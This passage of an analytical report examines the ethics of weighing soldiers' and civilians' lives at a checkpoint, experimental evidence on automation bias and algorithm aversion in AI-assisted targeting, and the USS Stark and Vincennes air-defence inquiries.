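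Kasher and Yadlin also objected that no state accepts collateral damage when it polices its own citizens, so requiring equal care would forbid it everywhere and help terrorists who hide among civilians. But Margalit and Walzer do not demand equal treatment in everything. In an exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they accepted that a state owes its citizens health care, police protection and much else that it does not owe foreigners. In their reply to Kasher and Yadlin, they also accepted that a state may risk soldiers to rescue its own people without promising to do the same for others. They argue that citizenship stops mattering when the soldiers themselves create the danger.

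Luban defends a similar view by comparing soldiers to drivers. A driver may do more for her compatriots than for strangers, but she may not drive less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are foreign. Likewise, he allows soldiers to be more heroic for their own people, but not to lower the minimum of care they owe everyone else.

Kasher and Yadlin disagree with Margalit and Walzer less in practice than the rhetoric suggests. Kasher and Yadlin accept that soldiers should bear costs to spare civilians, but say that "cost" does not require "jeopardy". They would presumably want the checkpoint to have warning signs, flares and a long approach. Margalit and Walzer reply that warnings are not enough, because some people are too old, sick or frightened to leave, and someone may have to go and look. The argument about w is therefore mostly about what soldiers should do after they have taken every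 precaution that is safe for them.

### Valuing soldiers less, or treating killing as worse

Kasher and Yadlin ask why Walzer considers a soldier's life worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour. McMahan answers that nobody in the debate claims this. Soldiers can have reason to accept more risk without their lives being worth less, and he gives two such reasons that apply in most wars.

One reason is that soldiers, like police officers and firefighters, have taken on the job of protecting people. McMahan describes an officer who has two ways to stop a gang from beating someone. The first is safe for the officer but injures the victim, though less badly than the gang would. The second leaves the victim unhurt but injures the officer, less badly than the first would injure the victim. The officer should choose the second, while a passer-by with no duty to intervene could choose the first.

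The other reason is that killing is generally worse than letting someone die. If the soldiers fire on an innocent family, they kill four people, whereas if they hold fire on a bomber, they let the bomber kill two. Even someone who values all six lives equally can think the first outcome is more than twice as bad.

If killing an innocent person counts twice as much as failing to save one, a false positive gets more weight while a soldier's life keeps the same value. The checkpoint threshold is then 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8. Halving the weight of a soldier's death gives the same threshold, so we can't infer from a system's threshold whether its designers have discounted soldiers' lives.

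Discounting harm to soldiers and giving extra weight to killing lead to different thresholds when the people at risk change. Suppose the soldiers are safe in a bunker, but a hostile car would kill two shoppers at a market. The discount no longer applies, so the threshold for anyone who uses it falls from 0.8 to 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. Anyone who gives extra weight to killing keeps it at 0.8. If the bomb would kill the two soldiers and ten shoppers, the discount barely matters, since the threshold is 0.25 with w at 1 and 0.27 with w at 0.5. A discount for soldiers therefore makes little difference for a battery that defends a city.

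Kasher and Yadlin dispute that killing is worse than letting die in these cases. They wrote in 2005 that when a democratic state can and should protect its citizens, letting them die is tantamount to killing them. McMahan replies that by saying "should", they assume what they need to prove. Luban reports a harder objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar. If the duty not to harm innocent people always outweighed the duty to protect, nobody could justify a humanitarian intervention, because every war harms some innocent people. So the extra weight for killing must have a limit. Luban answers that soldiers usually don't have to choose between pacifism and bombardment, because they can fight at closer range. That is a good answer for a commander planning an assault, but less so for a soldier who is already ten metres from a car.

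McMahan gives some ground to the soldiers as well. He describes an intervention to save 100 prisoners, of whom their government is going to kill 50 at random. If a rescue would kill 5 of the prisoners, each one's chance of survival still rises from 50 to 95 percent. People who stand to gain in this way can fairly bear some of the risk of their own defence, he argues, whereas uninvolved bystanders cannot. He therefore considers NATO's bombing in Kosovo in 1999 somewhat less objectionable than Israel's conduct in Gaza, because many of NATO's victims were people it was trying to save. (He still condemns it, since NATO shifted virtually all of the risk.)

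Kasher and Yadlin draw nearly the opposite lesson from a similar distinction. They write that Western forces in Afghanistan were fighting for the benefit of Afghan civilians, while Israel does not fight in Gaza for the benefit of Gazans. They therefore refuse to apply to Gaza the restraint that Western commanders showed in Afghanistan. If the family in the car are the people the soldiers came to protect, McMahan has a reason to lower the threshold slightly, while Kasher and Yadlin have a reason to raise it. McMahan thinks the soldiers' professional duty and the wrong of killing largely offset his reason for lowering the threshold.

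A different argument gives soldiers extra weight because an army needs them. Luban objects that this counts the soldier twice, once as a person and once as an asset, but the civilian only once, even though she might be a surgeon who would have saved thousands. McMahan accepts a limited version, in which there is a reason to protect soldiers if losing them would lead to more wrongful killing later. But that is equally a reason to let their own side's civilians die to protect them, so an army that uses the argument only against foreign civilians is applying it inconsistently.

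### Should doubt make a killing worse?

So far this report has treated a false positive as equally bad whether the soldiers were nearly certain or guessing. In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015), Lazar argues instead that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was at the time that the person was innocent. He gives two reasons. A killer who ignores a large chance of innocence shows the victim more disrespect. The killer also reveals a willingness to kill in every other situation where the chance of innocence is no higher, which makes people less secure.

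If Lazar is right, the cost of a false positive rises as p falls. He does not offer a formula, but here is a simple invented one. Let each wrongful death count as 1 plus the probability that the victim was innocent, so that it counts as 1.1 when the soldiers were 90 percent sure and 1.5 when they were 50 percent sure. At equal weights, they should then fire if

(1 − p) × 4 × (2 − p) < 2p

The threshold comes to about 0.72, compared with 0.67 without the adjustment. A steeper penalty for doubt would raise it further.

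Lazar uses the idea to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. From the attacker's position, even a soldier who has done nothing to deserve attack is more likely than a civilian to be a legitimate target. This supports stronger protection for civilians without relying on the risk soldiers accepted. It also supports treating some false positives as worse than others. Shooting a farm worker in a village where almost nobody belongs to an armed group is worse than shooting one who had wandered into an enemy trench.

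Yitzhak Benbaji sees limits to the argument and tentatively suggests that civilians' immunity depends partly on a convention between warring sides. Adjusting the formula also risks counting the same doubt twice, because the factor (1 − p) already penalises uncertain attacks. Lazar claims there is an additional wrong, but someone who thinks the dead family suffered the same wrong either way will want to leave the formula unchanged.

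A simpler approach would set one standard of proof for every killing, like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt". Lazar's *In dubious battle* considers and rejects this approach. One difficulty is that, at the checkpoint, a standard of 0.95 would require soldiers to hold fire at a probability of 0.94, even if the car had one person in it and a crowded market stood behind them.

### Did the soldiers consent?

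The most natural reason for giving less weight to harm to soldiers is that they agreed to the danger. This reason is strongest for someone who enlisted in peacetime with other jobs open to her, a choice many soldiers never had.

A correspondent wrote to The New York Review of Books in 2009 that being killed is an occupational risk for professional soldiers, but not for the conscripts and reservists who made up most of the Israeli army. Kasher and Yadlin agree, and they reject the reply that soldiers in elite Israeli units are volunteers. A conscript who asks to join the paratroopers is only choosing between units, since he has to serve in any case.

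McMahan thinks most conscripts have a duty to accept risk even though they did not volunteer. If a country is fighting a just war and cannot find enough volunteers, people who are fit to fight may have a duty to join, and the duty to accept risk comes with the role. He makes an exception for people whom a state has conscripted unjustly. He is unsure about recruits who enlisted because they were poor and had almost no alternative, and says the answer may depend on how strong the pressure was and whether social injustice caused it. It would be harsh to count these recruits' deaths for less because they signed a contract when they needed the pay.

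A threshold based on consent would also make civilians' safety depend on whether the soldiers volunteered. If volunteers have a w of 0.5 and conscripts have a w of 1, a family whose car has a p of 0.75 is safe at a checkpoint guarded by volunteers but not at one guarded by conscripts. The family has behaved the same way at both, and what the army owes them can hardly depend on how it recruits.

It is also unclear what soldiers have consented to. By McMahan's account, ten Israeli soldiers died in the Gaza operation of 2008–09, including four killed by their own side. Everyone who joins an army knows that this happens, but knowing about a danger does not excuse whoever carelessly causes it. A driver who hits a cyclist through inattention has wronged her, even if she knew that drivers make mistakes.

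When both errors would kill soldiers, the threshold for firing depends on which risks the soldiers accepted. Suppose an air-defence crew of ten sees an object that is either a missile aimed at them or a friendly jet with two people aboard. If every soldier's death carries the same weight, w cancels out and the threshold is 2 / (2 + 10), or 0.17. If soldiers accepted enemy fire but not friendly fire, and a death from enemy fire therefore counts for half, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 5), or 0.29. Anyone who thinks consent justifies this discount should therefore want air-defence crews to be more certain that an object is a missile before they fire on something that might be a friendly jet.

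Consent seems to matter more for deciding who should be in danger than for weighing their deaths. It explains why the army may send these two soldiers, and not two shopkeepers, to stand beside the road, but it does not make the soldiers' deaths less bad.

### When the operator is not in danger

If a camera and a gun operated from another country replace the soldiers at the checkpoint, a bomb in a hostile car destroys only equipment. A false negative then does almost no harm, so the threshold is close to 1 whatever the value of w, and the operator may not fire on four people at 0.8 to save a camera.

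Remote operators usually have more at stake than equipment, however. If a drone crew is watching over a patrol, a missed threat may kill the patrol, and those deaths count as much as they would if the crew were present. But the crew cannot count its own safety when weighing the errors, or use fear as an excuse. It can often wait and look again without endangering itself, so any loss from delay falls on the patrol.

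Fighting from a distance has usually put civilians at greater risk. NATO's pilots in Kosovo flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft fire to reach them, which made it harder to identify targets. NATO had no combat deaths, but more civilians died than would have if the pilots had flown lower. Luban centers his argument on a similar choice, between fighting at close range and destroying buildings from afar. He mentions in passing that drones might one day distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers at close range can, but sets this aside as science fiction.

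If a remote weapon gives its operator as close a view as a soldier on the ground would have, there is no trade-off between soldiers' safety and civilians' safety. McMahan describes a duty to accept risk where this spares civilians, and sending a pilot into danger spares none if an uncrewed aircraft would provide an equally good view. But flying an uncrewed aircraft high to avoid its being shot down, and misidentifying vehicles as a result, is harder to defend than what the pilots in Kosovo did, because they were protecting their own lives.

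One might also ask whether people who face no danger may kill at all. Margalit and Walzer say that combatants are legitimate targets because they have the capacity to injure. A rifleman who cannot injure an operator thousands of kilometres away can still injure the patrol or the people in the next village, so on this account he remains a target as long as somebody is within his reach. If nobody is, and nobody soon will be, the justification looks weak. McMahan rejects the premise that the capacity to injure makes someone a legitimate target. A police officer defending someone against a gang has that capacity too, and it does not entitle the gang to attack her. He thinks people become liable to attack through their own conduct, so the operator's safety does not affect whether they are liable.

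### The weights that people apply

Not all soldiers favour force protection. In February 2009, Luban asked ethics teachers at the US Military Academy what they thought of calling in air strikes on buildings to keep troops safe. Three majors who had fought in Iraq and one colonel replied, and all four thought soldiers must accept some added risk. One of the majors was unsure whether a soldier should treat his own life as worth less than a civilian's, but wrote, "I insist that he must not treat his own life as more valuable." His view limits w to 1 or less. Luban says that four officers who teach ethics are a tiny and unusual sample.

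Military medics' answers to survey questions give slightly broader evidence on loyalty. Luban cites research by the ethicist Michael Gross, who asked what a medic should do with one treatment kit and two wounded soldiers. Ten of 19 Israeli medics said they would treat their comrade first, even if the other man's injuries were worse. Among US military physicians who had deployed in the 1991 Gulf War, a third denied that medical need was the only criterion, and 22 percent said they would treat wounded prisoners only after all allied casualties. Luban stresses that most of the physicians still put need first. But these questions are about whom to save, and most people accept more favouritism there than in decisions about whom to kill, so the answers give no direct estimate of w.

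To infer from casualty figures how a government weighed its soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, we would need to know how many more soldiers would have died, and how many fewer civilians, if the army had fought differently. McMahan estimates that in the Gaza operation Israeli forces probably killed more than 100 civilians for every Israeli soldier whom Palestinian fighters killed, but this ratio alone does not show that Israel valued a soldier at 100 civilians. If closer fighting would have killed 200 more soldiers and spared 400 civilians, the decision against it implies a w of at least 2. If it would have killed only 10 more soldiers and spared the same 400 civilians, the decision implies a w of at least 40.

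Political pressure can increase the weight given to soldiers' lives even if no one defends the increase. Luban thinks President Clinton would not have intervened in Kosovo if it had required ground troops, because American voters had lost their tolerance for casualties after 18 soldiers died in Somalia. A government might then argue that low casualties are a military necessity, since it cannot keep fighting without public support. Luban replies that this argument would entitle the most faint-hearted public to kill the most foreign civilians.

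Commanders can also give more weight to sparing civilians. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led US and allied forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes to reduce civilian deaths. Lara Dadkhah, a defence analyst, complained in the *New York Times* the following February that the effort to spare civilians had gone too far. Part of her complaint is the empirical claim that restraint led to soldiers' deaths and failed missions. Comparing total deaths before and after the order cannot test this claim, because the number of troops and the amount of fighting changed too. A fair test would compare similar units in similar firefights, and would count any attacks by angry relatives of civilians killed in the months afterwards.

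The order is weak evidence that McChrystal gave soldiers' lives a low weight. American counterinsurgency doctrine held that killing civilians helps the enemy, so a general who cared only about his own troops and about winning might have issued the same restrictions. In the checkpoint notation, that general would have treated a false positive as worse without changing w.

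## How often do operators follow wrong recommendations or reject right ones?

A force can end up attacking at a different threshold from the one it chose, because a person decides whether to act on each recommendation. The system's threshold is the real one if that person approves everything, but the system has no effect if she ignores everything. The rejection rates in the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles were invented. Experiments provide some real rates, mostly from students, cadets and members of the public rather than people who choose targets professionally.

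### Why people follow an aid too much or too little

An officer with a good aid checks less than she would without one. This is partly the aid's purpose, since it would save no work if she had to check every answer fully. Automation bias begins when she checks less than the aid's accuracy warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) quotes a 1996 description in which the aid becomes a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing".

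Several things encourage people to defer to the machine. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that people avoid mental effort when a ready-made answer is available, and that a computer's answer looks objective. They also describe "moral buffering", in which a person defers to the machine, often without realising it, because sharing the decision softens the guilt if it goes wrong. Time pressure adds to these effects, because an officer with a minute to decide may have time to read the label on the screen but not to study the video behind it.

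People also check an aid less when it has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone whose aid has been right 200 times in a row has little reason to check the next answer. A more accurate aid can still be the better choice for armed forces, because fewer errors may get through even if operators catch a smaller share of them. If an aid makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and the operator catches half, 5 get through. If a better aid makes 1 error in 100 and the operator misses it, only 1 gets through.

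Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. Suppose the system marks a lorry as a rocket launcher, although the video shows a load of timber. An officer who approves the strike makes a commission error, whether she didn't look at the video or looked and still believed the label. Now suppose the system misses a launcher under netting. An analyst who would once have searched the whole picture watches only the boxes the system draws and does nothing, which is an omission error.

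Commission errors can kill the wrong people, but they can also cause a crew to miss a threat, as when the system wrongly labels an enemy aircraft as friendly and the crew believes it.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting advice that is good enough to follow. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, and inquiries into real shootdowns describe both. In some jobs, people should not override the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick when taking off from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But catapult launches are much alike,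 and engineers can test the computer on thousands of them, whereas targets vary far more and some are deliberately disguised.

### What operators learn from false alarms and from silence

Researchers on warning systems distinguish two ways operators respond to an aid. Compliance means acting when the aid gives an alert, and reliance means assuming that nothing is there when it doesn't. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance.

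To see why, suppose there are 100 launchers and 900 lorries, with the same overlapping scores as in the discussion of thresholds. The numbers are approximate.

| Cut-off score | Share of alerts that are right | Launchers among the vehicles without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 28% | 1 in 300 |
| 53 | 51% | 1 in 85 |
| 60 | 78% | 1 in 33 |

With the cut-off at 46, an officer soon learns that most alerts are wrong, so she answers them late or not at all. She also has good reason to trust the system when it raises no alert, so she stops looking at anything it hasn't marked. With the cut-off at 60, alerts are more often right, but the system misses more launchers. The danger is that she approves the roughly one alert in five that is a lorry and doesn't search for the 27 launchers the system missed.

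The designer of an aid therefore can't predict its effect from its error rates alone. Someone might choose a cut-off of 46 to miss almost no launchers. But if the officers lose patience and act on only half of the alerts, without being able to tell which are right, the force attacks 49 launchers. With a cut-off of 60 and officers who acted on every alert, it would have attacked 73. The analysts in Somalia reacted in much the same way when they gave up on Maven's flickering boxes.

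Operators probably learn about false alarms sooner than about misses. An officer can often see within seconds that a vehicle marked as a launcher is a lorry, but nothing draws her attention to an unmarked launcher until it fires. Her willingness to act on alarms (compliance) can therefore collapse in a day, while misplaced trust in the absence of alarms (reliance) can last for months. The two are unlikely to be fully separate, though, since an officer who is fed up with an aid's alarms may also stop trusting it when it gives none.

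### When nobody can check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of deference, from a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images of destinations for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

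In the laboratory experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. The 423 participants in an online version did so in 67 percent. Their accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, where it ended below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants did trust the robot more than its random advice warranted. But they could not have known this, because nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Counting the robot's disagreements would hardly have helped. An adviser who was right 72 percent of the time, like the laboratory participants, and whose mistakes were independent of theirs, would disagree with them in about 40 percent of trials (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), or about 5 in 12.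 The robot disagreed in about 6 in 12.

When two equally good observers disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so participants who thought the robot was as good as they were could expect to be right just as often if they switched to its answer. But they had no reason to think it was that good. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although they had seen no evidence that it could do the task.

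People did use some judgement. They were less likely to change an answer if it was right, and those who kept their answers had been more confident at the start (in the laboratory, about 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who changed theirs). They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Bad advice of this kind may therefore lead people to miss enemies somewhat more readily than to kill civilians, at least among people who aren't themselves under attack.

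The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid on a screen and in 65 percent with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. Making military software look less human would do little to reduce such frequent deference.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the memory task looks nothing like real targeting, and none of their samples was military. But an officer who receives only a name and a score is in a similar position to the participants, because she has an answer and no evidence of her own to check it against.

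### When operators can see for themselves

Dobos and colleagues found almost the opposite. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds each and had them use a simulated remote gun to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip, a person of unknown allegiance appeared, carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera. The cadets had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

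Neither the correct labels nor the incorrect ones made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets gave the labels little weight because they trusted their own eyes. Someone who can see a rifle learns little from a label that reads "rifle", and can easily dismiss the same label when it appears over a camera.

That is reassuring about commission errors, but it also means the correct labels didn't help. Each cadet watched 12 clips, so the study has fewer than 1,000 decisions, spread over many versions of the scenes, and could have missed a modest effect. The labels also named objects rather than recommending a shot. Armed forces buy such software largely for footage that is too blurred, brief or plentiful for people to judge by eye. Dobos and colleagues warn against concluding that the software would have no effect in battle.

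### Friend or enemy in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from a few features, such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The study randomized whether the advice was right.

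People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate depended on what they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that the chance of switching was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, beginners are impressed by AI because they have learned a little about it, but don't yet know where it fails.

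But switching is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the aid properly. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The curve therefore shows who followed the algorithm, but not whether they relied on it too much.

A smaller analysis comes closer to answering that question by looking only at changes of answer that turned a wrong identification into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, and not just make them more or less trusting.

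People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This fits the idea that pressure increases deference, but those rounds combined less time with a worse view, so we can't separate the two effects. More confident people switched less often. When an algorithm advised them, people who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

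### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds where an algorithm gave the advice, because a careful participant could see the right answer in the easier pictures.

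| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds compared | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

At face value, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public but rejected right advice just as often. Both comparisons depend on which rounds are included in the denominator.

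The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the rounds compared, about half of which had right advice. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent are better measures of how often a person accepts a bad recommendation. They come from Kahn and colleagues' analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, which adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and background in AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3.

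Even they probably understate the pull of the advice. If someone's first answer is wrong and the algorithm makes the same mistake, there is nothing to switch. The cadets had 77 percent of their practice rounds right and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were equally good, then wrong advice persuaded the cadets to give up a right answer about 11 percent of the time, and the public about 35 percent. (The test was harder than the practice, so both figures may be too low.)

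The figures for rejecting right advice have a bigger problem. If the advice was right in half of the rounds, then rejecting right advice in 45 percent of all rounds means rejecting about 90 percent of it, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes rounds in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, so that people who kept a right answer were counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the first answer, but the comparison seems too large for that. It has 1,592 rounds, while 702 people with five easy rounds each and an algorithm advising in four-ninths of them should give only about 1,560 rounds with algorithmic advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer.

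If this is right, the 44.4 and 45.1 percent figures don't show that either group is averse to algorithms, or that the two groups are equally averse. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's, so more of their supposed rejections would have been agreement with the algorithm, and they may reject good advice less often than the public does. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that failing to switch is only a proxy for aversion, since a person may keep an answer because she is confident in herself rather than because she distrusts the algorithm.

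The difference in following wrong advice looks real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain it, but say they can't prove this. The cadets did know more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of about 27 points. Yet in the data on wrong advice, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it had a detectable effect on errors, which weakens the case for AI education as the explanation.

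Other differences between the two groups might also explain the result. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, and the analysis adjusts for this using scores from five practice rounds, which are a crude measure of skill. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022, before most people were familiar with chatbots, and the cadets answered in 2025. Of the cadets invited, 45 percent chose to take part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

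Cadets also aren't serving officers, and have never had to clear a queue of recommendations at the end of a night shift with a commander waiting. The test could measure only commission errors, because people without advice had no chance to revise their answers. It can't show whether cadets would notice a threat that the algorithm had missed. Even so, Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which suggests that there is little evidence on the question.

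### Advice about whose lives to spare

The experiments so far concern questions of fact, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. A system might also influence how its users weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with an assistant in a realistic command-and-control simulation. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced five options in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians and no soldiers would result in about 6 million deaths, and saving all the soldiers and no civilians would result in about 4 million. The other three options were compromises.

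After the cadets had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, and the share was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (49 percent) or a human (48 percent). The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense. Twenty-eight of those 30 cadets changed their choice again, including 16 who returned to their original choice.

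These answers aren't right or wrong in the way an identification is, so the study can't measure automation bias. The cadets also knew they were being asked the same question again after advice, which may have prompted some to change their answers for the sake of it, and there was no control group that answered three times without advice. But if the effect is real, half the cadets adjusted the weight they gave to soldiers' lives on an assistant's advice, and most adjusted it again a few minutes later. A force that has settled its weighting carefully should probably not let the software present arguments for a different one at the moment of decision.

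### What serving officers say they trust

Evidence from experienced officers concerns their opinions rather than their decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of hypothetical systems to estimate how much each feature matters. The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control, and when there was international oversight. They also considered the balance between harm to civilians, harm to soldiers and mission success.

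Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. In an earlier article, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members were generally doubtful about teaming with machines in a war against an opponent of similar strength.

These results make blind enthusiasm for AI among senior officers unlikely. They are weaker evidence about automation bias, which doesn't require enthusiasm. Holbrook's participants had heard the robot say it was fallible, yet most of their changes of mind still followed its random advice. An officer can sincerely believe that people must stay in control of AI and still approve a list without reading it properly. Measuring how often that happens would require giving serving officers recommendations with known errors and counting how many they approve.

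### What reduces each error

To prevent commission errors, Holbrook and colleagues recommend that operators form their own judgement before they see the system's. Operators could be given time to deliberate first, or see the advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance among people planning healthy meals.

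Making a judgement first clearly isn't enough to stop people from deferring to a machine, though. Everyone in Holbrook's experiments had answered before the robot disagreed, yet they reversed their answers in more than half of the disagreements. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether that would have led to even more reversals. Operators seem to need evidence they can return to. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. The review also warns that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

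Both remedies have drawbacks. Staff planning a strike on a depot have time to check a recommendation independently, but a crew facing a missile doesn't. Giving advice only on request doesn't prevent omission errors and could make missed threats more common, because an officer who hasn't noticed a launcher won't think to ask about it.

The effect of telling operators how reliable an aid is varied between studies. In the nine-country survey, describing the algorithm as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised switching by less than 2 percentage points. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or algorithmic, was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was as likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to the advice's accuracy. An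 accurate label should reduce commission errors with a poor aid and wrongful rejections with a good one, while a false label would increase them. The Air Force's targeting tool shows that an aid's estimate of its own reliability can be far too high.

Armed forces mention training more than any other remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it together with better design and procedures. The evidence from West Point and the nine countries is consistent with training reducing commission errors, but neither study assigned training at random. West Point could do so fairly easily by giving a random half of a class the AI course a term before the other half and testing both halves in between. The test would need to include threats that the aid doesn't mark, or it would again fail to measure omission errors.

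Accountability might counter moral buffering, since people who expect to explain a decision have more reason to check it. None of the experiments above varied accountability. How it affected the balance between the two errors would depend on which decisions operators had to explain. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An officer who expects an inquiry after every mistaken strike, but none after a missed launcher, will probably reject more recommendations, both right and wrong. That would spare some lorry drivers, but it would also raise the threshold above the one the force had chosen.

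## What did inquiries into air-defence errors find?

The crews of two American warships made opposite air-defence errors in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. In May 1987 the crew of USS Stark failed to defend the ship, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators listed the Stark incident among the influences on the Vincennes captain's decision to fire.

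### USS Stark: a threat in plain view

The official inquiry, in the copy released by the Department of the Navy (2018), reconstructs the attack on the Stark almost minute by minute. On the evening of 17 May, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter flew south over the Gulf. An American radar plane tracked it, and another US warship broadcast the fighter's position every few minutes, adding that it was flying the pattern Iraqi jets flew when attacking ships. The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the officer running the combat information centre, where the crew tracks targets and controls weapons, to watch the Mirage closely. The rules of engagement were clear about self-defence: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

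At 9.03 pm, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it the standard warning. The officer answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. It fired the first of two Exocet missiles at about 9.07, around the time the officer saw the turn and began to prepare. The weapons control officer's station was empty. The technician who operated the ship's automatic anti-missile gun had gone to the toilet, and the gun stayed on standby. The crew sent its first warning at 9.08, when a missile was already on its way. The Stark did not fire, and both missiles hit it at about 9.09.

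The sensors had detected the Mirage, so it was the crew who made the false-negative error. The officers had assumed it would pass no closer than 11 miles, and their team was preparing to collect data for a routine report. They had some reason to assume this, since Iraqi jets had flown two similar patterns that morning. But the low probability of attack justified only holding fire. Sending a warning and filling the empty seat would have had almost no downside even if the Mirage was harmless.

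Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, concluded that the ship's weapons could have protected it if the crew had used them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

### USS Vincennes: what Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

After the attack on the Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. The new rules emphasised that captains did not have to wait to be shot at, and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews. The Stark's own rules had already allowed a captain to fire first, so the change was partly one of emphasis.

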